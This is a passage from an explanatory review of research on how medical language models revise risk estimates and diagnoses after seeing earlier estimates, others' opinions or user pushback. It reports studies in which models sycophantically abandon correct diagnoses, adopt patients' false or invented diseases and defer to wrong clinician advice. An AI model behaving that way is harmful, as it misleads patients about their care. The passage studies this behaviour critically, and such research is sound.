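A score of 0 means that harmful and helpful changes were equally common, and 1 means that every change was harmful. The score excludes unchanged cases, so a model that changed a tenth as many predictions in the same proportions would also score 0.208. The score therefore has to be read alongside the average error, which rose by 3.62 points.

### A correct update can count as harm

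The outcome is either 0 (no ventilator) or 1 (ventilator), and the asymmetry score depends only on whether the model's percentage moved towards the outcome. Suppose ten patients each have a true risk of 30%, and the model gives them all 20% without its earlier estimate and 30% with it. Three of them later need a ventilator and seven don't, so the model moved closer to the outcome for three patients and further away for seven. Its score is (7 − 3) / (7 + 3), or 0.4, which is nearly twice the score of Qwen3-8B, even though every 30% estimate is exactly right.

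Something similar probably explains much of the 0.208. Half of the later snapshots belong to patients without ventilation, and some of the others came more than 24 hours before it started. The outcome was therefore 0 more often than 1, and a general rise in the estimates would do "harm" more often than good. The estimates did rise, by 9.50 points on average. If the rise had nothing to do with which patients were getting worse, and ventilation followed 31% of the snapshots, the average error would grow by:

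9.50 × (0.69 − 0.31) = 3.61 points

This is almost exactly the increase that Zeng and Zhang found, and 31% is a plausible share for this group of patients.

They also calculated the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where lower is better. It is a fairer test because a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true risk. Over all 6,580 snapshots, the score was 0.281 without the earlier estimates and 0.284 with them. The earlier estimates changed the model's answers a lot without improving them, but the evidence that they made the answers worse is weaker than it appears from the 46% and 30% figures.

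Neither Brier score is good, since a model that answered 50% every time would get 0.25. The AUROC, which is the chance that a patient who goes on a ventilator gets a higher estimate than one who doesn't, was 0.545 without history and 0.541 with it. Guessing gives 0.5. Zeng and Zhang acknowledge the weak discrimination and say they set out to study revision, not to build a good predictor. That is a fair defence of comparing the two answers, but the word "harmful" is hard to interpret when the model was moving between two nearly useless estimates.

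### Changing only the earlier estimate

In real records, the earlier estimate and the patient's condition change together. To separate their effects, Zeng and Zhang set the earlier risk estimate to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% and kept the current record and the rest of the prompt identical. They left the other fields of the earlier assessment blank. The model gave a new estimate for each of the five versions.

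Raising the supplied risk from 10% to 90% raised the model's new estimate by an average of 26.2 points (95% confidence interval 25.7 to 26.6), or about 3 points for each additional 10. This is roughly the effect of giving the supplied number 30% of the weight and the estimate the model would make from the record alone 70%. With those weights, a patient the model would otherwise put at 40% would get 31% after a supplied risk of 10% and 55% after a supplied risk of 90%.

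The averages are smoother than the individual answers. In about 30% of snapshots, at least one increase in the supplied risk lowered the model's new estimate.

Zeng and Zhang also report that misleading numbers increased the average error by 0.262 compared with helpful ones, but this is the same 26.2-point result in another form, not separate evidence. They counted 90% as the helpful number and 10% as the misleading one for patients who went on a ventilator, and the reverse for other patients. In both cases, the difference in error equals the distance between the model's two answers.

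The experiment does show that the number itself changes the answer. The physician-reply swap on the forum threads couldn't show this, because it changed the content, length and style of the earlier replies all at once.

### When an earlier estimate deserves some weight

Relying on an earlier judgment is often sensible. Suppose the pregnant woman with the headache reports flashing lights in a new chat, where the model has only a note of its last assessment, which reads "high risk, call the maternity unit today." The note doesn't mention her pregnancy, but her pregnancy is the reason for the assessment. A model that ignored the note would lose information that isn't in her latest message.

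The intensive-care design makes this explanation unlikely. The last snapshot comes 24 hours after admission, and every snapshot covers the previous 24 hours, so intensive-care data from hour 6 are still in the record at hour 24, apart from details lost in the summary. The summary gives the latest, lowest, highest and median values for each measurement, and the number of readings. An earlier assessment might preserve some information about the order of events, or a laboratory result from before intensive care, but little else.

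An earlier estimate can help even when no facts are hidden, because averaging two estimates of the same patient tends to improve on either alone if their random errors differ. A weight of 30% on the earlier estimate could then be reasonable. The ventilation results show no such benefit, though, since the AUROC fell slightly when the model could see its real earlier estimates.

Neither justification applies to the invented numbers. Zeng and Zhang chose them without regard to the patient, so they contain no information about the patient's lungs. But the model had no means of detecting this, because the prompt presented the number as its own previous assessment. A doctor who found "90%" in a colleague's notes would also hesitate to write 10%. The blank reasons beside the number were grounds for the model to discount it, but the experiment doesn't establish by how much.

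The experiment shows that later assessments depend on the earlier number, but whether to call this anchoring depends on how much weight that number deserved. Zeng and Zhang warn against reading it as a human-like anchoring mechanism. A sharper test would supply the same earlier estimate with and without the measurements behind it. A model that uses its history sensibly should rely on the estimate more when the measurements are missing.

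### Changing only the patient's condition

For the other intervention, Zeng and Zhang held the earlier assessment and the earlier measurements fixed and changed the new ones. They made the patient's breathing worse or better by matched amounts:

| Strength | Breaths per minute | Oxygen saturation | Oxygen flow | Risk after worsening | Risk after improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 4 | 2 points | 1 L/min | +16.4 points | −11.7 points |
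| Moderate | 8 | 4 points | 2 L/min | +30.9 points | −18.7 points |
| Strong | 14 | 7 points | 4 L/min | +45.2 points | −25.6 points |

Qwen3-8B forecasts poorly, but it passed the basic checks and evidently responds to a patient's breathing. Its estimates moved in the right direction in at least 97% of the worsening cases and 87% of the improving ones, and almost always moved further when the change was larger. When the new entry only repeated the old measurements, 97% of the estimates did not change.

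Changing the earlier risk from 90% to 10% in the previous experiment lowered the new estimate about as much as a strong improvement in the patient's breathing did.

The gap between the last two columns grows from under 5 points to almost 20. Part of that could be simple arithmetic, because a patient whose earlier risk was 30% has 70 points of room above and only 30 below. Suppose bad news takes that patient to 65% and good news takes them to 15%. The raw changes are 35 and 15 points, which looks like a strong bias towards bad news. But each change uses up the same share of the available room:

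- worsening: 35 / 70 = 0.5
- improving: 15 / 30 = 0.5

Zeng and Zhang call this room "headroom" and subtract the second share from the first. In the example, the result is 0. In the real data, it was −0.030 for subtle evidence, 0.061 for moderate evidence and 0.158 for strong evidence. The correction slightly reverses the bias for subtle evidence but leaves some bias for moderate and strong evidence.

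Headroom is only a rough correction because Bayes' rule doesn't move a probability in proportion to the room available. Suppose a patient at 10% has two possible findings of equal and opposite strength, with likelihood ratios of 8 and 1/8. The first should raise the risk to 47%, which uses 41% of the room above. The second should lower it to 1.4%, which uses 86% of the room below. A perfect model would therefore score −0.45 for this patient and +0.45 for one who starts at 90%.

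With strong evidence, the corrected asymmetry was 0.324 in the group with the lowest earlier risk and between 0.036 and 0.067 in the other three groups. A perfect model would also score above zero at high earlier risk, so the small positive scores there aren't evidence of bias. The large positive score at low earlier risk is surprising because a perfect model would score below zero there.

The most likely explanation is that the matched changes were not equally informative. For example, a patient might start at 16 breaths a minute with 97% oxygen saturation and no extra oxygen. Strong worsening would take them to 30 breaths a minute, 90% saturation and 4 litres of oxygen a minute, which would alarm any doctor. The same changes in reverse could not show a strong improvement, because saturation can't exceed 100%, oxygen flow can't fall below zero, and slowing to 2 breaths a minute would be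 an emergency. The experiment kept values within physiologically possible limits, so for patients like this one the improvements must have been much weaker evidence than the deteriorations.

Low-risk patients are the most likely to have near-normal measurements, which would explain why the asymmetry is concentrated among them. Even a correct model would react more strongly to bad news than to good news in these patients. The experiment would be more convincing if it included only patients sick enough for either change to be plausible, and if physicians rated whether the two changes were equally informative.

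The question still matters in practice. If a model really is slow to lower its estimates, it could keep recommending close monitoring for patients who have recovered. This is less harmful than missing a deterioration, but it could take up scarce intensive care beds.

### A second outcome and larger models

Zeng and Zhang repeated the comparison for vasopressors, drugs that raise dangerously low blood pressure, here given as a continuous infusion. They assembled a new set of 2,000 stays from the same database, and the results were very close:

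| Qwen3-8B | Ventilator | Vasopressors |
|---|---|---|
| Later predictions made worse | 46.2% | 46.7% |
| Later predictions improved | 30.3% | 28.8% |
| Asymmetry score | 0.208 | 0.237 |
| Average upward shift | 9.5 points | 10.0 points |
| Increase in average error | 3.6 points | 3.4 points |
| Effect of raising the supplied risk from 10% to 90% | 26.2 points | 24.5 points |
| AUROC, without and with the earlier estimate | 0.545, 0.541 | 0.574, 0.582 |

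The supplied number's influence clearly isn't limited to ventilators. The harm is again uncertain, because the estimates rose by about the same amount in a group where half the patients never received the drugs. The AUROC also rose slightly, so the history made the ranking of patients by risk slightly better while increasing the average error.

They also compared eight models on the ventilator cases. The average error increased in all of them, by 0.4 to 3.6 points, and the asymmetry score was always above zero. For three families, they tested a smaller and a larger model:

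| Family | Smaller model | Asymmetry | Larger model | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 8B | 0.208 | 32B | 0.137 |
| Mistral | 7B | 0.163 | 24B | 0.064 |
| MedGemma | 4B | 0.130 | 27B | 0.154 |

The score fell by about a third in one family and by more than half in another, but rose in the third, a medical version of Google's Gemma. This is too little evidence to show how model size affects the score. All eight models have between 4 and 32 billion parameters and run on local hardware, so the comparison doesn't cover the leading commercial models.

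Qwen3-8B also had the highest asymmetry score and the largest increase in error of the eight models. Zeng and Zhang ran both controlled interventions only on this model, with its reasoning mode switched off. The 26.2-point figure may therefore be closer to a worst case than a typical one.

Evidence on commercial models comes mostly from outside medicine. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested 11 models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on judging tasks that companies automate, such as reviewing code or moderating content. The models judged the same items either alone or after a long run of mostly positive or mostly negative verdicts. Their judgments shifted towards the earlier verdicts by an average of 0.17 standard deviations, roughly from the 50th to the 57th percentile. The effect is small but very unlikely to be chance, given almost 76,000 calls to the models. The test differs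 from reassessing one patient, because the earlier verdicts were on other items and nobody told the models to keep or revise them.

A medical experiment in *Same Facts, Different Updates* comes closer. Models divided a scarce resource between two patients by assigning each a probability, then saw the scenario again with one extra sentence about the patients. In three of the four models, the extra sentence shifted the probabilities differently, often in opposite directions, depending on whether the model could still see its previous answer. The scenario has no correct split, so the experiment shows that seeing the previous answer affects the update, but not whether it makes the update worse.

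### Do artificial tests exaggerate the effect?

*Boards-style benchmarks overestimate prior-chat bias in large language models* (Stanwyck, Adibi and colleagues, medRxiv, 2026) concludes that tests modelled on the exams that certify US doctors exaggerate how much earlier conversation influences a model's later answers. The study is factorial, meaning that the researchers varied several conditions and tested them in combination. This design can show whether earlier chat matters more with one kind of question than with another. In *ThreadMed-QA*, Munnangi and Savage cite the study to support testing models on realistic conversations over several turns.

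The argument is plausible. An exam question offers a short list of answers, and a planted remark favouring a wrong one can easily mislead the model. Any switch to that answer would count as a complete failure. In an open conversation, the model can mention the earlier idea, explain why it no longer fits and move on.

Zeng and Zhang didn't use exam questions, but their invented estimates are artificial in a similar way. A model that had just read a patient's record would rarely put the risk at 90% when the record supports 10%, and it would normally give reasons for its estimate. In the more realistic version, which used the model's real earlier assessments, the history changed the answer by 14.9 points on average, compared with 26.2 for the most extreme pair of invented numbers. The smaller effect is still large enough to change a decision.

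Asking a model for a judgment may also affect its next one. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 rated a suspect's guilt in simplified criminal cases, either only at the end or partway through as well. Both the order of the evidence and the extra rating influenced the final answer, though less in GPT-5.2 than in GPT-4o. However, *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans* reports that the position of evidence had a stronger influence on newer models than on their predecessors.

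Any test that stops a case to ask for a diagnosis puts that diagnosis into the model's history, where it can affect the next one. When Feng and colleagues measured probabilities, they avoided this problem by asking the question in a copy of the conversation. Testers who want to know how a model behaves in ordinary use should do the same, unless the product itself will ask for repeated estimates.

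### Two prompts and a filter

Zeng and Zhang tried two prompts to keep Qwen3-8B from relying on its earlier assessment. One told it to assess the current evidence before considering the earlier assessment. The other warned that the earlier assessment might be wrong, outdated or overconfident.

They measured the old estimate's pull as how much closer the new estimate was to it when the model saw the history than when it didn't. If the old estimate was 60%, and the model gives 30% without seeing it and 45% after seeing it, the gap shrinks from 30 points to 15, so the pull is 15 points. The two prompts reduced the average pull by only 1.4 and 1.3 points. The first made no significant difference to the error. With the second, the share of predictions that got worse rose by 4 points.

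The first prompt may not have been tested fairly. The model read the earlier assessment before it wrote anything, and it had no visible reasoning in which to work out a first estimate. Two separate calls, with the earlier assessment included only in the second, would ensure that the model makes its first estimate before seeing that assessment.

Zeng and Zhang then built a filter that works outside the model, which they call Evidence-Validated Longitudinal Update (EVLU). It follows these steps:

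1. Get one estimate without the earlier assessment and one with it.
2. Compare seven respiratory measurements with the previous snapshot. Each counts +1 if it clearly worsened, −1 if it clearly improved, and 0 otherwise.
3. Add up the counts.
4. Use the estimate with history only if the total is far enough from zero and has the same sign as the change that the history caused. Otherwise, use the estimate without history.

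Suppose the model estimates 30% without history and 45% with it. The patient's oxygen saturation has dropped from 95% to 91%, the oxygen flow has risen from 2 to 4 litres a minute, and nothing else has changed much. The total is +2 and the history raised the estimate, so the filter accepts 45%. If the history had lowered the estimate to 20%, the filter would have gone back to 30%.

| Total required | Later predictions that use history | Harmful share of changes | Asymmetry score |
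|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | All | 60.4% | 0.208 |
| At least 2 | 5.6% | 46.9% | −0.062 |
| At least 3 | 1.7% | 41.6% | −0.169 |

A threshold of 1 barely helped, with 58.4% of changes still harmful. With a threshold of 2, the filter kept 258 of the 3,503 changes caused by the history, or 7.4%. (The table's 5.6% is a share of all 4,580 later predictions, including those the history did not change.) If the 258 changes had been chosen at random, about 60% would have been harmful, so the filter does select better ones.

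It may do so partly by keeping more of the downward changes. Most of the history's effect was upward, and most outcomes were 0, so any method that favours downward changes will do well on this score. Random selection doesn't control for that, but random selection with the same mix of upward and downward changes would.

Even with the filter, the average error was no lower than with no history (the difference was 0.046 points). A hospital could get the same accuracy from this model, and save a call, by never showing it its earlier estimates. That wouldn't be safe when the old assessment is the only record of something important, as in the note about the maternity unit. In such cases, the hospital would do better to pass on the facts behind the assessment, such as the woman being 30 weeks pregnant, without the risk estimate.

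## Can models tell new evidence from someone's opinion?

In Zeng and Zhang's experiments, the model was swayed by a judgment presented as its own. In ordinary use, models also receive other people's judgments. Suppose the pregnant woman with the headache sends one more message. She might report that a urine test found protein, or she might say that her neighbour thinks it's a migraine. The model receives either message as text, but only the test result is a clinical finding.

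*BeliefScope* (2026) varies new evidence and social pressure separately. In its healthcare scenario, a patient has a respiratory illness that could be viral or bacterial. The new evidence is a sputum culture that grows a harmful bacterium, and the pressure comes from a clinic director who expects a prescription before the holiday closure. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) similarly distinguishes messages that only disagree from messages that supply relevant information.

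Another person's diagnosis contains no new finding, but that person may know more than the model or may have noticed its mistake. A model that rejected every suggestion would get full marks on a test where all the suggestions are wrong, but it would also ignore a colleague who was right. A useful test therefore needs both correct and incorrect suggestions.

### The same wrong diagnosis from two sources

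Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ROUNDS*, gave seven models the 1,035 MINT cases one piece at a time. After the last piece, each model had to name a diagnosis without a list of options, and could abstain. The team then added an opinion and no further findings. For each case, they had picked one wrong diagnosis in advance, and they attributed it either to several experienced clinicians who had independently reviewed the case or to several neighbours with no medical training. The model then gave its final diagnosis. These are the percentages that were right:

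| Model | No advice | After the neighbours' advice | After the clinicians' advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 72.9 | 72.8 | 58.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 56.2 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.6 | 43.8 | 37.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | 61.4 | 61.8 | 25.0 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 44.7 | 40.6 | 20.9 |
| Med42-70B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 20.1 |
| Med42-8B | 46.2 | 42.3 | 7.7 |

The neighbours made little difference to accuracy, but the clinicians lowered it in every model. The gap between the two sources ranged from 4.6 to 38.2 percentage points.

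The wording also differed between the two sources. The clinicians had "concluded" what the diagnosis was, while the neighbours "agreed that they think" it. Fang and colleagues ran a control with GPT-5-mini that changed only the description of the source. Accuracy was 64.9% with clinicians and 71.8% with lay people. This 6.9-point gap is about half of the original 14.1 points, so the source matters, but the rest of the wording probably does too. The team didn't run this control on the medical models, which had the largest gaps.

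After the clinicians' advice, GPT-5-mini lost 159 correct diagnoses, about a fifth of those it had. It abstained on 43 of these and replaced the other 116 with wrong diagnoses, 88% of which matched the clinicians' suggestion. It lost only 20 after the neighbours' advice. The instructions told the models not to abstain merely because a case was difficult, which may have discouraged abstaining.

The accuracy figures are probably too high. GPT-5-mini also judged the answers that a text-matching program couldn't settle, and two resident physicians who checked a sample confirmed only 69% of the matches GPT-5-mini had accepted. If only the matching program scores the answers, the gap for MedGemma-27B shrinks from 36.8 points to 25.9, but all seven models still do worse after the clinicians' advice.

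### Five clinicians who disagree

In another set of conditions, the opinion came from a panel of five clinicians. Between one and four of them supported the correct diagnosis, and the rest supported the wrong one. Accuracy rose with every extra supporter in all seven models. Increasing the number of supporters from one to four raised accuracy by 6.8 points for Qwen3-4B, the smallest gain, and by 64.9 points for Med42-8B, the largest.

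Part of that comes from hearing the right answer at all, since recognising a diagnosis is easier than producing one. To separate this from the effect of the votes, the team ran three models on the same conversations with and without vote counts:

| What the advice contained | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-4B | Med42-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the wrong diagnosis | 59.4% | 41.9% | 9.8% |
| Both diagnoses, no votes | 82.9% | 49.9% | 66.1% |
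| Both, with 1 of 5 clinicians right | 62.4% | 43.4% | 20.1% |
| Both, with 2 of 5 right | 74.4% | 46.9% | 45.0% |
| Both, with 3 of 5 right | 83.2% | 49.9% | 83.8% |
| Both, with 4 of 5 right | 90.0% | 55.7% | 91.6% |

Med42-8B mostly gives the majority's answer. Qwen3-4B's answers hardly change with the votes, which made it look fairly robust in the first experiment, where all the advice was wrong. Here, ignoring the votes lowers its accuracy, and it is still wrong in 44% of cases when four out of five clinicians are right.

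GPT-5-mini abstained most often (15.4% of cases) when three clinicians backed the wrong diagnosis and two backed the right one. When three backed the right diagnosis and two the wrong one, it abstained in 9.2% of cases. This difference is sensible if the model already leaned towards the right diagnosis, because a narrow majority against its own answer would leave it less certain than a narrow majority in favour.

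The layout of the votes affected Qwen3.8-27B more than it should have, whatever weight the votes deserve. The team presented the same votes either as a one-sentence summary or as five separate statements. When one clinician out of five supported the correct diagnosis, Qwen3.8-27B was right in 46.0% of cases with the summary and 63.8% with the statements. GPT-5-mini's accuracy barely changed (64.0% and 65.5%).

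### Sticking and switching

*Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests suggestions that aren't attributed to anyone. Its "stick-or-switch" design splits a multiple-choice question across several turns. The model first chooses between the correct answer and one wrong option. At each later turn, it sees another wrong option and can stick with its answer or switch. The test ends when the model picks a wrong option or there are no more wrong options to show.

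The team calls holding on to the correct answer positive conviction. They test negative conviction by replacing the correct answer with "None of the above", so the model should abstain at every turn. Flexibility is the ability to stop abstaining when the correct answer later appears.

They measure conviction as a survival rate, the share of questions on which the model has kept the target answer at every turn so far:

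C_T = (1/n) × Σ (kept at turn 1 × kept at turn 2 × … × kept at turn T)

Each "kept" is 1 or 0, and the sum runs over all *n* questions. One slip makes the product 0, even if the model later changes back to the right answer. A four-option question requires three choices. If a model keeps the right answer 90% of the time at each one, its survival rate is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, or 73%. The survival rate therefore falls with each choice even if the pressure never increases.

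Guo and colleagues tested 17 models on three sets of medical questions. These are some of the results on MedQA, in percent:

| Model | Right with all options at once | Kept the correct answer to the end | Kept abstaining to the end | Switched to a wrong suggestion after abstaining | Switched to the right one after abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5 | 89.8 | 69.5 | 4.2 | 93.1 |
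| GPT-4o | 85.5 | 80.0 | 41.0 | 15.4 | 92.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6 | 56.3 | 32.7 | 38.5 | 91.8 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 70.2 | 5.9 | 6.1 | 49.2 | 47.7 |
| Average of all 17 | 57.4 | 41.0 | 25.0 | 36.3 | 65.7 |

The drop from the first column to the second, which the team calls a "conversation tax," averages 16.4 points on MedQA but is less than one point for GPT-5.2.

They report a drop twice as large, 32.4 points, when the right response is to abstain. That number is unreliable because their abstention and accuracy tables list the same starting figures for every model, so they seem to have subtracted abstention rates from accuracy rates. The final rates can still be compared, and they support the same conclusion less strongly. On average, models kept a correct answer to the end in 41% of cases and an abstention in 25%.

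For GPT-5.2, persuasion doesn't explain much of the difference. Once it had abstained, it switched to a wrong suggestion only 4.2% of the time. If that rate holds at later turns, most of its lost abstentions must come from its first answer, when it picked a wrong option over "None of the above" before anyone had suggested an alternative. Handler and colleagues found the same weakness when they deleted the correct option from exam questions.

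Guo and colleagues also describe "blind switching", in which a model adopts right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate. Qwen 3 8B, 14B and 32B do this, as do some of the smallest models. The three Qwen models accept about half of all suggestions, whereas a model biased toward agreeing with the user would accept nearly all of them. On the other two question sets, they kept the correct answer to the end in about 13% of cases, almost exactly the 12.5% expected if each of three choices were a coin flip. They were probably answering at random, perhaps because of how the prompts or answers were formatted.

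Most of the other models accept correct suggestions more often than wrong ones. On MedQA, GPT-5.2 was 22 times as likely to accept a correct suggestion as a wrong one, while GPT-4o was 6 times as likely and Llama 3.1 70B was 2.4 times as likely. On harder cases from medical journals, GPT-5.2's ratio fell below 5 because it accepted 20.1% of the wrong suggestions.

### Users who keep objecting

Users may also disagree more than once. In *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) challenged ten models four times in a row, first expressing mild confusion, then repeating the objection, giving a personal counterexample and doubting the AI's credibility. Their metric, Resistance, is the share of cases in which the model hasn't changed its answer by a given turn. It is also a survival rate, but it counts every change as a failure, even one from wrong to right.

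In 897 diagnostic cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash still held its first answer after all four challenges 94.2% of the time, GPT-5 83.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 16.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer in more than half the cases after the first challenge, which was the mildest. On 1,000 yes/no/maybe research questions, the corresponding figures for the three models were 38.5%, 17.4% and 15.5%. Newer models have since replaced all three.

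Kim and colleagues also compared how often models keep wrong and right answers. On the research questions, GPT-5 kept 31.6% of its wrong answers and 11.6% of its right ones, a ratio of 2.7. They conclude that models defend wrong answers more confidently, but hedging could also explain the difference. The team noticed that models tended to choose "maybe" and stay with it, and a user's doubts don't contradict "maybe". If many of the wrong answers were "maybe", models would keep them for that reason alone.

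A language model wrote the challenges, and some of them contained real arguments. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded the user's point that a tumour was more common in younger patients, then explained why the diagnosis still fitted. A model that reconsiders after such a message isn't just giving in to pressure. Every model also appeared to resist better when the judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of o4-mini, though the ranking of the three companies stayed the same.

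*The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) separates arguments from clinical findings more carefully. A simulated patient describes a case, and the model ranks its top five diagnoses. For three more turns, the patient insists on a diagnosis without adding clinical information. It can be the correct diagnosis, a close but wrong one, an unrelated disease, a problem in an unrelated organ, or a disease that doesn't exist. The patient may argue from online research, another AI's answer, a long history of dismissive doctors, or fear of the model's diagnosis. In two control conditions, the patient names no disease and either asks a practical question or just expresses doubt.

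On average, nine models adopted the patient's false belief in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when the belief was close to the correct answer. In those close cases, the rate was 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 15.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The patient who complained of dismissive doctors was the most persuasive, at 43.0% across all nine models.

Counting adoptions misses a lot, because models often move to a third diagnosis. The team therefore also measures how far the whole ranked list shifts, using the Jensen–Shannon distance. If *P* is the spread of probability over diagnoses before the pushback, *Q* is the spread afterwards and *M* is the average of the two:

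distance = √(½ KL(*P*, *M*) + ½ KL(*Q*, *M*))

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The distance is 0 for identical lists of diagnoses and largest for lists with nothing in common. If a list changes from 60% migraine and 40% tension headache to 40% migraine and 60% tension headache, the distance is about 0.15.

| Model | Adopted the invented disease | Top diagnosis changed after a practical question | Top diagnosis changed after bare doubt | List shift after a practical question | List shift after bare doubt |
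|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 7.8% | 48.4% | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.8% | 20.2% | 63.3% | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| MedGemma-27B | 26.2% | 4.7% | 40.5% | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 50.0% | 6.2% | 91.5% | 0.22 | 0.78 |

Claude Sonnet 5 never adopted an invented disease, but it changed its top diagnosis in almost half the conversations where the patient only expressed doubt. This is more worrying than the rates at which models adopted invented diseases, because unexplained doubt is about the weakest evidence a patient can offer. Rewording can inflate the measured change in the list of diagnoses, so the conversations where the patient asks a practical question are needed as a baseline.

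The adoption figures for invented diseases also need careful interpretation. In the team's example, a glass worker with silicosis insists that he has "Vorliera syndrome", and Gemma-3-27B ranks "Vorliera Syndrome (Hypersensitivity Pneumonitis)" first. The model attached the made-up name to a real lung disease, but the diagnosis is still wrong.

MedGemma-27B, a medically trained version of Gemma-3-27B, deferred to patients much less often than the original model. In ROUNDS, MedGemma-27B ignored neighbours' opinions and followed those of clinicians. Medical training may make models defer more to doctors and less to patients, although ROUNDS didn't include the original Gemma for comparison.

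On the exam cases, when the patient's belief was correct, Claude Sonnet 5 corrected about 17% of its wrong diagnoses and Llama-3.1-8B corrected about 73%. Llama adopted correct beliefs only 4.9 percentage points more often than close but wrong ones, so its higher rate doesn't mean it was better at telling them apart. Still, Claude's low rate shows that a model that sticks to its diagnosis can leave errors uncorrected even when the patient is right.

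### How much should an opinion count?

All these studies treat a move towards a wrong opinion as a failure. Yet a sensible doctor who hears that several colleagues disagree will become less sure, even before hearing their reasons. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) notes that we could use Bayes' rule to calculate how far the model should move if we knew its initial confidence and how informative the source was, but that we usually know neither.

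Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, try to get around this by comparing sources. They ask a model for a probability in three versions of the same question. A medical version might go as follows (their own tasks were predicting how conversations end and judging what is moral or culturally acceptable):

1. The woman has protein in her urine. How likely is pre-eclampsia?
2. Anna believes it's pre-eclampsia because of the protein. How likely is it?
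3. I believe it's pre-eclampsia because of the protein. How likely is it?

The model may reasonably update on Anna's opinion. But without any information about Anna or the user, it has no reason to give the user's opinion more weight than hers. Any extra shift from the second version to the third is therefore sycophancy.

Atwell and colleagues measure the movement in log-odds. GPT-4o-mini moved by 0.323 when a third party held the belief and by a further 0.075 when the user did. Starting from 50%, that would take it to 58% and then 60%. Comparing only the first and third versions would have made all ten points look like sycophancy, when only two depend on who holds the belief. Llama 3.2 3B moved by a further 0.624 when the user held the belief, enough to go from 50% to 65%.

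The first version also presents the evidence as a known fact, while the other two present it as someone's reason for a belief. A model might trust the evidence less when it is presented as a reason, which could hide part of the effect of Anna's opinion.

BASIL's second measure compares the probability a model states with the one its other answers imply. The team asks the model for a starting probability and for how likely the evidence would be if the outcome were true or false, then applies Bayes' rule. Suppose the result is 47%. If the model says 55% on its own and 65% after hearing the user's belief, the opinion has increased its error. If it moves from 35% to 45%, the opinion has reduced the error, but only by accident. In the study's results, opinions generally increased the error where models had already moved too far and reduced it where they hadn't moved far enough.

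The 47%, however, reflects the evidence but not the opinion. In effect, BASIL gives every opinion a likelihood ratio of 1. That may be fair for an anonymous user's opinion, but it's wrong for an experienced clinician's. A test of clinical models has to account for how reliable the adviser is, which BASIL doesn't do.

To calculate the likelihood ratio for an adviser's opinion, the tester needs to know how often the adviser names a disease when the patient has it and how often when the patient doesn't. Knowing that the adviser is right 80% of the time isn't enough, because it doesn't give those two rates. Suppose a model puts a woman's chance of pre-eclampsia at 20% and of migraine at 80%, and a doctor who has read the same conversation as the model says it's pre-eclampsia. If such doctors say pre-eclampsia for 70% of similar women who have it and 20% of those who have migraine, the likelihood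 ratio is 3.5. The odds of pre-eclampsia rise from 0.25 to 0.875, a probability of 47%. A neighbour might say pre-eclampsia for 30% of the women who have it and 25% of those who have migraine, a ratio of 1.2, which raises the probability only to 23%.

A second doctor who independently agrees would take it from 47% to 75%. But if the second doctor has talked to the first, or tends to misread the same clues, the agreement is worth much less. With a ratio of 1.2, the probability would rise only to 51%. (She needs immediate care at any of these probabilities.)

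By this reasoning, some of the lost accuracy in ROUNDS may be rational. Three independent clinicians with a ratio of 3.5 each have a combined ratio of about 43, so a model that gave a different diagnosis a 95% probability should lower it to 31%. The clinicians in ROUNDS were wrong every time, but the models weren't given that information.

The panel results allow a rough estimate of when listening pays off. GPT-5-mini was right in 72.9% of cases without advice, 64.3% when four of the five clinicians were wrong, and 90.1% when four were right. If *q* is the share of such panels whose majority is right, listening breaks even when:

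64.3 + *q* × (90.1 − 64.3) = 72.9

That gives *q* = 33%. For MedGemma-27B, which follows clinicians much more readily, the same calculation gives 45%. When four out of five real clinicians agree, they are presumably right more often than that, so even MedGemma would probably gain from listening to them. The estimate is generous because every panel in ROUNDS includes at least one person with the right answer, and a real panel might not.

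A better test would mix right and wrong advice in known proportions, tell the model each adviser's track record, and check whether its probabilities change by as much as that record justifies. It would also have to specify whether the advisers had conferred and whether any had examined the patient, since an examination might have revealed something the model hasn't seen. There is some reason to expect models to do badly. *Resist, Update, Reject* (2026) cites a finding by Ashkinaze and colleagues that base models give a source's popularity about twice as much weight as its reliability, and trains a model to follow the stated reliability instead.

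In a clinic, nobody will have an exact track record for each adviser, but the model can ask what the opinion is based on. If the doctor answers that the woman's blood pressure has risen to 160/110, the model can use that finding instead of guessing how far to trust the doctor. ROUNDS and stick-or-switch give the model little chance to ask, because both require an answer as soon as the suggestion arrives.

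## What happens when a warning sign appears late or the patient plays it down?

The woman with the headache mentions flashing lights only in her fourth message. A model can fail her by not treating her case as more urgent after that. It can also fail her by telling her to go to hospital, then withdrawing that advice when she replies that it's probably just tiredness.

### Five urgency levels for one conversation

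Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, tested the first kind of failure on conversations between a triage nurse and a patient. The nurse's job is to give an acuity label on the Emergency Severity Index, which works through four questions:

1. Does the patient need a life-saving intervention now? If so, the level is 1.
2. Is the situation high-risk, or is the patient confused or in severe pain? If so, the level is 2.
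3. How many kinds of resource, such as blood tests, scans or intravenous fluids, will the patient need? None means level 5 and one means level 4.
4. If the patient needs two or more, is any vital sign in a danger zone? If so, the level is 2, and otherwise 3.

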